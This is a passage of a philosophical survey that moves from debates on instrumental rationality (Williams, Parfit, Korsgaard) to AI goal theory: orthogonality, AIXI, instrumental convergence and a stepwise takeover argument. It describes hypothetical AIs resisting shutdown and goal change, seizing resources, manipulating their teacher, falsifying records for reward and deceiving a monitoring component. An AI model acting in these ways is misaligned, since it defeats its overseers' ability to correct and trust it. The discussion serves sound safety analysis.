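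In *Weighing Goods* (1991), Broome replies that two outcomes should count as different only if the difference makes it rational to prefer one of them. Cowardice may well be such a difference, but the order in which a collector acquired her paintings usually is not. With this rule the axioms constrain preferences again, but applying them requires judging which differences are worth caring about, and that is a judgement about the content of preferences. Broome concluded in 1993 that a moderate follower of Hume, who lets reason govern the pattern of preferences but not their content, has no stable position. Such a person must either let reason judge some preferences or admit that the axioms require nothing.

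This strong argument challenges the division of labour that made decision theory look neutral. The best answer is that the agent's own concerns determine which outcomes count as different. If Maurice really minds being a coward, the two evenings at home differ for him, whether or not he ought to mind. To stop people from inventing concerns after the event, an observer can prefer the simplest account that fits the rest of their behaviour, one of the constraints the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists. A collector who pays the dealer three times and then complains about the lost money was not paying for a more interesting history of ownership. But this approach turns the axioms into a way of interpreting people, and it's less clear that someone whose behaviour fits no simple account is irrational for that reason.

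The problem hardly arises for the hospital planner. Its designers specified that it scores plans by the number of files they close, so two plans that close the same number count as equally good, even if they differ in other ways.

Even on Broome's view, reason is needed only where a pattern of choices would otherwise look inconsistent. The murderous doctor's preferences are already consistent under the most ordinary description of the outcomes, so showing that he is irrational requires a different kind of argument. From the late 1970s, philosophers debated whether such an argument exists.

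### Williams on reasons a person can reach

Bernard Williams's *Internal and External Reasons* (1979) begins from the idea that if something is a reason for a person to act, that person must be able to act for that reason. Williams proposed that people have a reason to do something only if they could decide to do it by deliberating soundly from what already motivates them. These motivations include desires, loyalties, projects and habits of feeling.

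The view is more demanding than it may sound. If a man wants a gin and tonic but mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin, he has no reason to mix its contents with tonic. Deliberation also covers much more than finding means. It includes working out how to fit several projects into one life, or vividly imagining what it would be like to get one's wish.

Williams's opponents believe in external reasons, which apply to people whatever motivates them. In a story by Henry James, Owen Wingrave's family insists that he has a reason to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. Williams argues that for the family's supposed reason to move him, Owen would have to come to believe in it by reasoning correctly, and acquire a new motive as a result. But Williams sees no way for Owen to reason correctly to that new motive if he has no existing motive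 to start from. His family could bully or inspire him into enlisting, but that wouldn't show him that he had a reason to enlist.

Williams's view implies that the murderous doctor has no reason to spare his patients if sound deliberation from his own motives could not lead him to spare them. Others may still call him cruel and have excellent reasons of their own to lock him up, but they can't truthfully say that he is overlooking a reason he has. Most real doctors have some affection, shame or professional pride from which deliberation could lead them to spare their patients.

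Korsgaard replied to Williams in 1986 that their dispute depends on which kinds of deliberation are sound. If Kant was right that pure reason can move people, then sound deliberation can lead from any set of motives, including the doctor's, to sparing the patients. Williams's requirement that reasons be reachable from a person's motives is compatible with Kant's view, so it doesn't count against it. This seems correct, because Williams still needed Hume's doubts about pure reason to conclude that some people cannot reach moral reasons.

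Philosophers also disagree about what happens when deliberation seems to change an end. Henry Richardson describes a politician who plans to help homeless people in order to impress voters. As he thinks about their lives, their condition appals him, and he comes to want to help whether or not it wins him the election. Richardson concludes that the politician has reasoned his way to a new final goal. Fehige, who defends a moderate instrumentalism, thinks the politician has discovered a goal he already had. For Fehige, to desire something is roughly to be pleased by the thought of it when one pictures it fully, so a wish that disappears on closer inspection was never a real desire.

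On either description, helping is now rational for the politician. The difference matters more for people whom the same exercise does not move. Fehige accepts that one person may lose interest in a thing after picturing it fully while another stays interested, and that neither need be making a mistake. A murderous doctor who pictured his patients' suffering in every detail might only become keener.

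### Parfit on Tuesdays and agony

Derek Parfit thought some preferences are irrational in themselves, and in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he described a man who has one. The man cares about his future pains and pleasures as other people do, except that he is indifferent to any that will come on a future Tuesday. He would rather have a very painful operation next Tuesday than a much milder one on Wednesday. He has no false beliefs. He knows the pain will be just as bad, that he is the one who will feel it, and that on the day he will mind it as much as anybody. Parfit calls this Future-Tuesday-Indifference. Bostrom later cited it when explaining why his thesis is about intelligence and not about rationality.

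A defender of pure consistency could object that this man's preferences let others take his money. On Monday he would pay a little to move a mildly painful operation from Wednesday to Tuesday, even if that made it much more painful. On Tuesday morning, when Tuesday's pain matters to him again, he would pay to move it back. A dealer could collect both payments every week. But losing money is hardly his main problem, because if the hospital allowed no changes, he would lose none and still spend Tuesday in agony to avoid mild pain on Wednesday. Parfit argues that the name of the day gives him no reason to accept that.

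In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit turned this into a general argument. Many philosophers hold that all reasons depend on what people want, or would want if they knew the facts and thought carefully. But someone might know the facts, think carefully and still have no present desire to avoid future agony. The theory then implies that this person has no reason to avoid it. Parfit thinks that everyone has such a reason, so he rejects the theory. One can reply that the person will badly want the agony to stop when it comes, and that this future desire supplies the reason. But that reply abandons the idea that reasons come from what people care about now, and its defenders have to explain why a future desire should give a reason to someone who is indifferent to it now.

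Sharon Street (2009) defended the man who is indifferent to agony on future Tuesdays. She argued that philosophers' examples of this kind leave out most of the details, and that if we imagine a perfectly consistent person who lives this way, he seems alien but not irrational. Readers will differ about that, but the judgement that agony is worth avoiding is about as secure as any judgement about reasons, and it is odd to give it up for a theory of what reasons are.

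On Parfit's view, the murderous doctor has strong reasons to give up his aim, because suffering is bad whoever has it, and he is failing to respond to those reasons. This goes further than saying that everybody has a reason to avoid their own agony, and someone can be certain of that but less certain that everybody has a reason to care about a stranger's. Parfit's view also gives no grounds for expecting the doctor to change. Parfit's examples are people who know every relevant fact and plan competently, so he assumes that such people could exist.

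### Nozick, Korsgaard and Hubin on what efficiency presupposes

Robert Nozick, in *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), called instrumental rationality the default theory because philosophers can all accept that it is rational to pursue one's goals effectively, even if they disagree about what else reason requires. Hubin adds that a Humean view of this kind seems to underlie decision theory, game theory and most social science, and that most of its opponents keep it as part of their own theories.

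Nozick thought the default theory was incomplete. He wrote that philosophers have "no adequate theory of the substantive rationality of goals and desires", and tried to go a little further than Hume. He proposed, among other things, that a rational person will normally want to keep whatever they need to make choices, such as life and the ability to think. The murderous doctor can easily meet this condition, since he needs to stay alive and think clearly in order to kill. On Nozick's account, the doctor also passes the instrumental test, which is the only one everybody accepts, so anyone who calls him irrational has to rely on a disputed standard.

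Korsgaard denied that the default theory can stand alone. *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (1997) describes Howard, who will die before he is fifty unless he has a course of injections now, but who refuses because he has a horror of needles. If people's ends are whatever they most want at the time, then Howard's end is to avoid needles, and he is pursuing it very efficiently. We could not then say that he is failing to take the means to his end, as we might want to. Her objection to Hume applies here too, since on that account nobody could ever break the rule that we should take the means to our ends.

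We can say that Howard has gone wrong only if we distinguish his end from the desire he happens to act on. Korsgaard argues that willing an end is committing oneself to it, and that this commitment can persist despite fear. People who treat such a commitment as binding must think they have a reason to pursue the end. A duty to take the means therefore presupposes reasons for the end, because if no end could be worth pursuing, neither the commitment nor the demand to take the means would bind anyone.

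It follows that the murderous doctor can't consider himself required to fetch the poison unless he also thinks his aim is worth pursuing, and Korsgaard, as a Kantian, thinks he can't justify that. She acknowledges that her argument allows an exception, in which he commits himself to his aim without thinking the aim good in any way. She calls this a heroic existentialist act. He would then have an end that he could fail to live up to, but no reason for it. In any case, he can be extremely good at getting poison without ever asking whether he is required to get it.

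Rippon offers another way to resist in *In Defense of the Wide-Scope Instrumental Principle*. Rippon notes that if people have reason to take the means only to ends they ought to have, it becomes hard to explain what is rational about reasoning well towards bad ends. Yet if merely adopting an end creates a reason to take the means, the doctor can give himself a reason to poison people just by deciding to. Rippon's solution is to apply the requirement to the end and the means together. The doctor must not keep his end while neglecting the means, and he can comply by giving up the end. On this principle, the inconsistency is irrational, but nobody is required to buy poison, and no prior view about which ends are good is needed. A doctor who keeps his aim and pursues it well also complies.

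In *Against All Reason?*, Finlay (2023) more radically doubts that there is an instrumental norm at all, a doubt that sceptical interpreters also attribute to Hume.

Donald Hubin replied to Korsgaard in *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality* (2001). She had argued that the instrumentalists' principle either gives nobody any real guidance or depends on an unstated further principle that people ought to pursue the ends they have. Hubin thinks this is a false choice because it assumes that instrumentalists are trying to establish what people ought to do, all things considered. He takes them to be assessing actions from the agent's own point of view, given what the agent values. Such an assessment does not need to rest on the claim that the agent's values deserve respect, just as a foreign lawyer can explain what a country's law requires of its citizens without thinking the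 law is just.

Hubin's reply works, but it makes instrumental rationality more modest than many of its defenders wanted. On this view, someone who calls the murderous doctor rational means only that his actions suit his values. That gives the doctor no justification he could offer to anyone else, and it doesn't imply that he should carry on. A detective who asks what the doctor has reason to do next is making exactly this kind of assessment in order to stop him.

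## From Norbert Wiener to the orthogonality thesis, 1960–2014

While philosophers were arguing about whether reason can judge a person's ends, engineers began to build machines that search for means. People set the objectives of these machines, which gave the old dispute a practical side. If someone sets the wrong objective, a more capable machine might correct the mistake, or it might only pursue that objective more thoroughly.

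### Wiener on the purpose put into a machine

The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) disputed the common belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it, citing programs that played checkers. Such a program gave numerical weights to things like captured pieces and mobility, and chose the move with the highest total. It periodically stopped playing to review past games and adjust the weights to fit those that had ended in wins. After 10 to 20 hours it could beat the person who had programmed it, though its aim was still to win at checkers.

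Wiener then considered a more dangerous case, in which an army uses a learning machine to decide when to launch its missiles. The machine would have to learn from war games, because real nuclear wars would kill humanity before the machine had enough examples. If the rules for winning the games differed from what the country wanted, the machine might sacrifice the nation's survival to win on points. Similarly, a bottle factory run for maximum output could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener compared such machines to the magic in folk tales, which grants wishes literally. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death.

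Wiener concluded that people need to check beforehand whether "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". His warning applies to machines that people cannot effectively interfere with once started, because the machines act too quickly or irrevocably. An owner who visited the warehouse every week would lose only a few days' worth of bottles. Later writers often leave out this condition when they quote him.

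Wiener also worried that an intelligent machine would not stay obedient. Slave owners, he said, want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together", and many clever Greek slaves must have dominated their Roman masters. Those slaves, however, had ends that did not come from their masters, while the bottle factory in his earlier example has no ends of its own and ruins its owner by doing exactly what he programmed it to do. The comparison with slavery therefore doesn't explain why a machine whose only purpose came from its owner would escape his control. Writers on AI offered an explanation about fifty years later, in the thesis of instrumental convergence.

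### A definition of intelligence that leaves the goal open

Wiener treated a machine's skill and its purpose as separate without defining either. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to define skill mathematically. They collected psychologists' definitions of human intelligence and took their common element to be an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

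In their model, an agent acts, the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward, and the cycle repeats. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed 50-cent coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. The actions are the guesses 0, 1 and 2, the observation is how the coins fell, and the reward is a dollar or nothing. With fair coins the player should always guess 1, which is right half the time, while 0 and 2 are each right a quarter of the time. If the coins are biased, a good player will eventually notice and change the guess.

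To get a single score for an agent, Legg and Hutter add up how well it does in every environment that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | The agent, described by how likely it is to take each action after any given history |
| μ | An environment, described by how likely each observation and reward is after any given history |
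| E | All environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1 |
| V(π, μ) | The total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ |
| K(μ) | The complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it |
| 2^(−K(μ)) | The weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit |
| Υ(π) | The agent's universal intelligence |

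An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 11 bits has half that weight. Legg and Hutter justify these weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Someone who sees the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 in an intelligence test should give 10 as the next number, although a complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, gets a very low score because it can only play chess. A simple program that keeps statistics on which actions led to rewards would score higher.

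Legg and Hutter use rewards because they can't assume that every agent understands language. People train dogs the same way, with treats for the tricks they want. The definition places almost no restriction on what earns a reward. A hospital could reward an agent for recoveries, for closed files or for deaths. If the coin game paid a dollar for every wrong guess, the player should always guess 0 or always guess 2, since either guess is wrong three times in four. A good learner will find the best policy in either version of the game, and neither version makes it more intelligent.

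The weights favour environments whose rewards a short program can generate, so the measure is not perfectly neutral between simple and complicated goals. But reversing a reward adds very little to the length of a program, so a goal and its opposite get almost the same weight. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Different weights would change which agents score highest, but they would still not determine what earns a reward.

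This definition lets people say precisely what skill is, and compare two agents, without deciding which goals are worth having. It can't prove that any particular kind of mind could exist. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment.

### AIXI and the limits of a single design

Hutter had already described AIXI, the agent that gets the highest possible score. It considers every program that could have produced its observations and rewards so far, and gives shorter programs more weight. It then works out what reward each course of action would bring under each program, and takes the action with the highest weighted average reward.

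For example, suppose that only two programs fit the evidence, one 3 bits long and the other 5 bits long. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, a ratio of four to one, so AIXI gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. An action that would bring a total reward of 10 under the shorter program and nothing under the longer one is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. An action that would bring 6 under the shorter program and 30 under the longer one is worth 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 30 = 10.8, so AIXI chooses it. The real AIXI has to do this for infinitely many programs and for every sequence of actions up to the end of its life, so nobody could build it. However, researchers had built a rough approximation by 2012, and Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, reports that it learned tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules.

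Hutter also asked what a robot controlled by AIXI would do in human society. He expected it to improve itself, and to manipulate or threaten its teacher to get more reward. He left open whether it would be friendly or psychopathic, and called most such questions "essentially unexplored".

AIXI will maximise whatever reward anyone attaches to it, but this does not by itself prove the possibility reading of the neutrality claim. Yudkowsky points out that AIXI-tl, a version with limits on computing time and program length, can pursue only goals about its sensory inputs, such as the reward signal. It would be hard to redesign it to pursue a goal in the outside world, such as creating huge diamonds. If a hospital rewarded such an agent for each recovery in its records, the agent would aim at the reward and not at healthy patients, so it would have no reason to avoid falsifying the records if it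 found a way.

AIXI therefore shows that extreme skill can be combined with any rule for giving rewards, but not that it can be combined with any goal. This doesn't refute the orthogonality thesis, because Yudkowsky takes it to require only that at least one possible design could have a given goal, not that every design could. A capable system of one kind may still be unsuited to the goal its builder wants.

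### Bostrom's argument for the orthogonality thesis

In 2012 Bostrom gave the possibility reading its name and its best-known defence. He begins by warning against imagining machines as people. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different, but their brains are nearly identical compared with the whole range of possible minds. Even an alien might well care about food, injury or its offspring, because it would have evolved. An artificial mind need not care about any of these. The argument shows that we shouldn't expect machines to be humane just because the clever beings we know usually have recognisably human concerns, but it doesn't settle which other minds are possible.

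Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly the capacity for instrumental reasoning, and argues that a search for the best plan can serve any goal. He pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where more or less every point represents an agent that could exist. The argument depends largely on his definition. A critic could define intelligence to require reasonable goals, and then no paperclip maximiser would qualify. Yudkowsky replies that if an agent can build a shell around a star to collect its energy, it makes no practical difference what we call it, which is a good answer for anyone who wants to know what the agent will do.

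Bostrom put the words "more or less" into his statement of the thesis to allow for exceptions, but these give little reassurance. A system may have too little memory to hold a complex goal, which limits only weak systems. A mind that wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent, but few people would want to build one.

Bostrom then answers the objection that enough intelligence might bring beliefs, such as that cruelty is wrong, which necessarily motivate anyone who holds them. This objection fails if Hume was right that beliefs never motivate anyone without a desire. But many philosophers reject Hume's view, so Bostrom describes three ways the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong.

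An agent might have a desire strong enough to override any motivation its beliefs produce. Believing that cruelty is wrong might give a file-counting agent some motive to keep sick patients in bed, but its desire to close files could still outweigh that motive every time. This is the most convincing of the three, because people often do things they sincerely believe are wrong.

Bostrom also suggests that an agent could become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring the beliefs that motivate action. To predict people well, it would have to know a great deal about their moral opinions. But it could know that people think cruelty is wrong without thinking so itself, just as an anthropologist can describe a taboo accurately without sharing it.

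Lastly, a machine might be so alien that nothing in it corresponds to beliefs and desires, in which case a theory about how beliefs motivate people would not apply to it. This suggestion adds the least to Bostrom's argument, because the condition he gives for it to work, that engineers could make such a machine pursue any given goal, is nearly the same as the thesis he is defending.

Bostrom takes no position on whether Parfit's man who is indifferent to agony on future Tuesdays is irrational. The man could still plan perfectly, and Bostrom's thesis is only about planning. He gives a similar reply about moral facts, that a superb planner might lack the faculty it needs to grasp them. This assumes that moral understanding can be missing while the rest of the mind works well, which would be harder if people grasp moral facts with the same abilities they use to grasp facts about medicine or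 economics. Bostrom offers no evidence about this, though his thesis requires only that such a mind be possible.

Bostrom says in a footnote that giving a machine an arbitrary goal, or one that respects human beings, may be possible without being easy in practice, even if we already knew how to build the intelligence. The thesis therefore doesn't imply that engineers will be able to give a machine the goal they choose, or that its goal will be random. Bostrom thinks we could often predict the goal, for example from what competent designers wanted, or from a human brain if the machine were a digital copy of one.

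### Armstrong on what a denier has to believe

Stuart Armstrong (2013), who worked with Bostrom at Oxford, defends a narrower version of the thesis in *General Purpose Intelligence*. He says that the thesis "taken literally, is false". An agent cannot stay intelligent if it wants to be much less efficient, or if it wants to impress people who would like it to be less efficient. Nor can it function if writing down its goal takes five planets' worth of material, or if checking what the goal is takes twenty years. He therefore excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals that are unmanageably complex. He argues that highly intelligent agents could exist with more or less any other goal.

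Armstrong tries to shift the burden of proof to those who deny the thesis. They must think there is some goal G that no efficient agent in the real world could have. They must then accept that a human society could not build an agent with goal G, even with a million years, vast resources and every reason to try, and that neither reward training nor evolution could produce one. They must also accept that a rich society determined to achieve G for itself could not do so, since the society would then be a capable agent with that goal.

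Armstrong has an answer to the objection that people who work towards G for money or out of fear do not have it as a final goal. A man with a gun to his head will work hard and intelligently at almost any task, and the gun does not change his abilities. An engineer could build the same arrangement into one machine, with a simple part that checks progress towards G and a clever part whose final goal is to avoid punishment by the simple part. The machine as a whole would then pursue G. This design fails if the simple part can't measure G or the clever part can deceive it, and AIXI has the same weakness.

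Armstrong describes two ways the thesis could fail for machines more intelligent than people. There might be large categories of goals that no superintelligence we designed could have, or all such machines might end up with one of a few goals. He finds the second possibility much less plausible, and quotes an online commentator who asked how good a chess computer would have to become before it started feeding the hungry. Designers would also try to prevent their machines from converging on goals other than the ones they had chosen.

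His most interesting argument concerns an oracle, a superintelligent system that only answers questions. A machine of ordinary intelligence with goal G could ask the oracle what each available action would lead to, then take the action that best served G. The two together would be a superintelligent agent with goal G. So if no such agent is possible, no oracle is possible either.

The argument has a gap. In the hospital example, the weak planner predicts the results of its plans perfectly but never finds plan C. A machine that queries an oracle only about actions it has thought of itself would have the same problem. The gap closes if the oracle can also answer questions such as "Which plan would close the most files?" Someone who denies the thesis would then have to explain why a system could identify the plan that leads to the most recoveries but not the one that closes the most files.

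Armstrong thinks he has made the thesis more likely, but not proved it, for machines that people could actually build. He says it matters to designers in practice mainly as a warning that they can't rely on high intelligence to produce good goals. He also warns that they may give a machine exactly the goal they intended and realise later that they wanted something else.

### The weak and strong forms

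The arguments so far leave open the possibility that a paperclip maximiser could exist only as a strange, defective design. It might need a blind spot to keep it from noticing that paperclips are pointless, and the blind spot might make it worse at everything else. To address this, Yudkowsky distinguishes two forms of the thesis in his article from around 2017 that includes the thought experiment about aliens who pay for paperclips. The weak form is that an agent with the goal exists somewhere among all possible designs. The strong form is that such an agent need not be twisted, inefficient or unusually complicated, and that its only difficulty is working out how to achieve its goal.

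If the strong form of the orthogonality thesis is true, an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake can be at least as good at making them as an equally intelligent agent that aliens pay to make them. If the agent that wants paperclips needed a blind spot, the paid agent would do better, and the strong form would be false.

The strong form is about how well an agent would think once it existed, whereas the practical reading is that capable agents are equally easy to build whatever their goals. A training method might almost never produce a paperclip maximiser, even if one would think perfectly well.

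Yudkowsky supports the strong form by extending the point that a paperclip maximiser only has to answer questions of fact. When it considers rewriting its own program, it estimates how many paperclips would result from running the new program, not whether the new program would be more justified. It can therefore reflect on itself without needing a blind spot.

The argument from reflective stability concerns whether an agent would keep its goal as it became more intelligent. Yudkowsky imagines offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses it because he doesn't want anyone to die and can see that he would kill if he took it. Likewise, a paperclip maximiser would refuse to turn itself into a friend of all living things, because that would lead to fewer paperclips.

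This is a good argument about agents that have a definite goal, foresee the effects of a change and judge them by their current goal. People often don't meet these conditions. Bostrom gives the example of adults who don't much like children but decide to have one, knowing they will come to love it for its own sake. A machine with vague or conflicting goals might change similarly, and the pill example gives no reason to expect a machine to have clear ones.

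There is some mathematical support for goal stability. According to Yudkowsky, by early 2017 researchers had described agents that can reason about their own programs and keep their goals when they rewrite themselves, and all these descriptions left the goal open. But the agents needed impossible amounts of computing time. Yudkowsky also reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano thought there was a significant probability that only some goals can survive reflection in powerful machines of realistic size. These might be goals about the machine's own sense data, which are the easiest to check during retraining. If only some goals can survive, the strong form of the thesis is false, and the goals that don't survive might include the humane ones that people most want machines to have.

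### Why different goals lead to some of the same means

Orthogonality alone gives little reason to fear a machine with a strange goal. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that advanced systems with almost any goal will tend to improve themselves, protect their goals from change, protect themselves from harm and acquire resources "unless explicitly counteracted". A machine that counts the grains of sand on a beach might therefore do harm, even though its goal sounds harmless.

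*The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) says the basic reasoning is simple enough for a nine-year-old to explain. A robot whose goal is to play good chess will play no chess if someone turns it off, so it should try to stay on, even if it doesn't fear death or value its life. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) says the robot would also resist anyone who tried to make it play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

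Bostrom developed the idea into the thesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that some means are useful for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. People have no urge to fill out their tax returns, but they do it to avoid trouble that would interfere with nearly anything else they want. He lists five such means and discusses exceptions to each.

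| Means | Why it usually helps | When it may not |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | An agent that still exists can go on working for its goal | Copies of the agent can do the work |
| Keeping the same final goal | An agent that keeps its goal will go on pursuing it | Others will only make deals with the agent if it visibly changes its goal |
| Better reasoning and knowledge | The agent makes better decisions | It can get reliable advice more cheaply |
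| Better technology | The agent gets more from the same materials | Development costs more than it brings in |
| More resources | Matter, energy and time are useful for almost any project | Rivals already hold them, or they cost too much to get |

Some goals rule these means out. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible. It also describes two AIs with the same goal, the weaker of which might destroy itself to leave the stronger in control. These are unusual cases, and Bostrom claims only that the means help with most goals, though later critics have questioned that claim too.

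Convergence also depends on what an agent can do. The strong hospital planner chooses among three plans, none of which involves preventing the managers from switching it off. Survival could matter to its choice only if it had many more plans to choose from and understood its own situation. This gives an answer to the puzzle in Wiener's comparison with slavery. A machine whose only purpose came from its owner might still resist him, because his interference would hinder that purpose.

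### From neutrality to danger

Bostrom presented the two theses together because they support a warning that neither supports alone. He repeated them in the book *Superintelligence* (2014), which reached a much wider audience. The argument is roughly as follows.

1. A highly capable agent could have more or less any final goal. This is the orthogonality thesis.
2. High capability therefore does not guarantee that an agent's goal is a good one.
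3. Someone builds a highly capable agent whose goal is in fact flawed. Orthogonality does not supply this premise.
4. The agent pursues its goal without limit, so that a little more success, or a little more certainty of success, is always worth having. Orthogonality does not supply this premise.
5. For most such goals, it is useful to stay in operation, keep the goal unchanged and gain resources. This is instrumental convergence.
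6. The agent therefore has reason to take resources that people need, and to stop them from correcting it or switching it off.
7. The agent is powerful enough to succeed. Orthogonality does not supply this premise.
8. People therefore suffer great and perhaps permanent harm.

In this argument, the orthogonality thesis counters the reassuring reply that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would also be clever enough to see that its goal was bad. The rest of the argument needs other support. Yudkowsky says the thesis matters because it implies both that people could build a nice AI and that, if they try and fail, the AI will not become nice by itself.

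The claim that the goal will be flawed is a prediction about engineers. Wiener's factory and war game show how easily this could happen, but both are imagined. Bostrom's reason for the prediction is that simple goals are probably easier to build in than human values. This is plausible, but as Armstrong observes, designers will aim for a narrow range of goals that they approve of, so the question is how often and how badly they will miss.

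Bostrom argues that an agent could pursue a modest goal without limit, just as it could pursue "as many paperclips as possible". Suppose an agent has to make exactly 32 paperclips and, having made them, is 99 percent certain that it has succeeded. Another inspection would raise this to 99.9 percent, and a further one would raise it slightly more. If the agent's objective doesn't penalise inspections, it will always prefer to do another, and it may acquire more resources to do so. But if its score falls a little with each hour of work or unit of energy it uses, another inspection will eventually not be worth doing. Designers can therefore limit the agent's efforts, provided that they think to include such a penalty and choose the right one.

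The premise about power also depends on circumstances. Bostrom's most alarming case is a superintelligence that has no serious rivals and can gather resources with very little effort by sending self-copying probes to other planets. For agents without that technology, he notes, gathering more resources may not be worthwhile. He also admits that rivalry between several superintelligent agents raises strategic questions that nobody fully understands. Wiener's concern about speed suggests that a machine may be too powerful without being superintelligent in every way, simply because it finishes before anyone understands what it is doing.

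## Objections to the orthogonality thesis and the replies

Almost everyone accepts that a chess program can play brilliantly without caring about people. Critics of the orthogonality thesis doubt that a machine able enough to understand human society and rewrite its own program could also lack such concern. Such a machine could presumably think about its own goals, and much of the dispute is about what would happen when it did.

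### Whether "intelligence" changes its meaning

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduce the argument that superintelligent AI could end the human species to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is the orthogonality thesis. They accept both premises, but only because they take "intelligence" to mean something different in each. If they are right, the conclusion does not follow.

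Müller and Cannon argue that in the premise about control, "intelligence" must mean general intelligence, a greater degree of the intelligence humans have. AlphaGo plays Go better than any person but threatens nobody, because it has no information about anything beyond the board. People can consider more than the game they are playing, so an adult playing chess with a small child may lose on purpose, or stop playing to deal with something more important. In the orthogonality thesis, "intelligence" means only skill at reaching a given goal. A machine with general intelligence could also evaluate whether its goal was worth having, and Müller and Cannon see no reason to expect it to keep a bizarre one.

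A defender of the thesis might answer that skill at reaching goals is dangerous enough by itself. Müller and Cannon respond by imagining AlphaGo+++, a vastly improved version of the Go program AlphaGo. In the usual stories, such a machine works out that it cannot win if someone turns it off, that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent, and that killing everyone would improve its chances. Yet it never works out that an honest win is more honourable than a bought one, or that some things matter more than Go. They think it is arbitrary to suppose that the machine can reach the first set of thoughts but not the second.

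The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that there is no such line. A superintelligence could consider any thought that people can, but need not accept them all. Greater intelligence makes it harder to believe that the moon is made of green cheese, because the claim is false. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go" to AlphaGo+++, then by that standard keeping a promise is no better than breaking it when both lead to the same number of wins. For the same reason, Häggström expects such a machine to refuse most changes to its goal, as Yudkowsky's paperclip maximiser would.

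The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a paperclip maximiser could not come to see that preserving ecosystems was worthier, and switch to that goal. Häggström answered that a machine that switched would never have had paperclips as its final goal. Its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. This answer makes final goals stable by definition, and Häggström admits that it is somewhat circular.

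His reply to Müller and Cannon is still mostly right. A mind may be called general because it can deal with any subject or because it can revise its final goals, and it needs only the first kind of generality to escape human control. Müller and Cannon also say such a machine could not have certain thoughts, but several of these include simple predictions, for example that world domination would mean suppressing people and might make them suffer. A machine could hardly plan a conquest without knowing this, though it might lack the concern that makes such knowledge a reason to stop.

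The objection therefore does not refute the possibility reading, but it does raise a doubt about the practical reading. People sometimes revise ends they hold dear. Häggström suggests that this happens because they have no clear view of their final goals, if they have any. A machine that learned to reason from human examples might be just as unclear about its goals, so reflection could change them. The risk of harm does not depend wholly on this dispute, since Müller and Cannon agree that a very capable machine without general intelligence could do great damage if people designed or used it badly.

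### Discovering moral truths and being moved by them

Häggström thinks that Müller and Cannon rely on moral realism without saying so. Other critics rely on it openly. They argue that a machine able to take over the world would have mastered mathematics and logic, whose truths are not learned by observation. If moral truths are similar, it would be odd for the machine to miss only these. They add that people can see that agony is no more acceptable on one day of the week than on another, so a far more intelligent machine should see that paperclips are not worth a single life.

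The comparison with mathematics is weaker than it looks. A mathematician who accepts a false theorem can eventually derive a contradiction from it, but the murderous doctor will find no contradiction in his aims, however long he thinks. If reasoning mainly makes a person's views more coherent, two equally able minds that start with different values may end with different values, even if only one set is right. Realists can answer that reasoning also lets people grasp truths they could not have reached by making their existing views more coherent. They may be right, but they then need a reason to think that an excellent planner will also have this ability.

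For moral realism to defeat the orthogonality thesis, a machine that discovered moral truths would also have to act on them. Müller and Cannon trace this part of the disagreement to Kant and Hume, and note that David Chalmers granted in 2010 that a purely instrumental superintelligence is possible. Häggström uses the name "Moral Realism Tall Order" for the three claims the optimist needs: there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and any such agent that learns them will act on them. Philosophers dispute all three. Someone who gave each claim a 70 percent chance, and treated them as independent, would give the combination about a 34 percent chance.

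The claim about action is especially demanding. Many philosophers believe that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong has some motive to avoid it. The Tall Order requires that motive to outweigh all others every time, but Bostrom's example of an overriding desire shows how it might not. Callous but brilliant people seem to be further evidence of this. Realists may reply that these people are weak-willed, and that a perfectly rational being would not be. But a machine could fall short of that ideal and still be extremely good at planning a war.

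Even a moral machine might not spare us. If true morality consists only of maximising pleasure, human brains are an inefficient use of matter, and the machine would have reason to turn them into something that feels more pleasure per kilogram. Bostrom discussed this possibility in *Superintelligence* and suggested that people might agree to give up almost the whole accessible universe to maximising pleasure and keep the Milky Way for themselves.

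The Tall Order would refute the possibility reading only if it held for every possible capable mind. A more cautious realist might claim only that capable machines will tend to become good. That is a prediction about the machines people will build, so it bears on the practical reading. The example of human philosophers is weak evidence for it.

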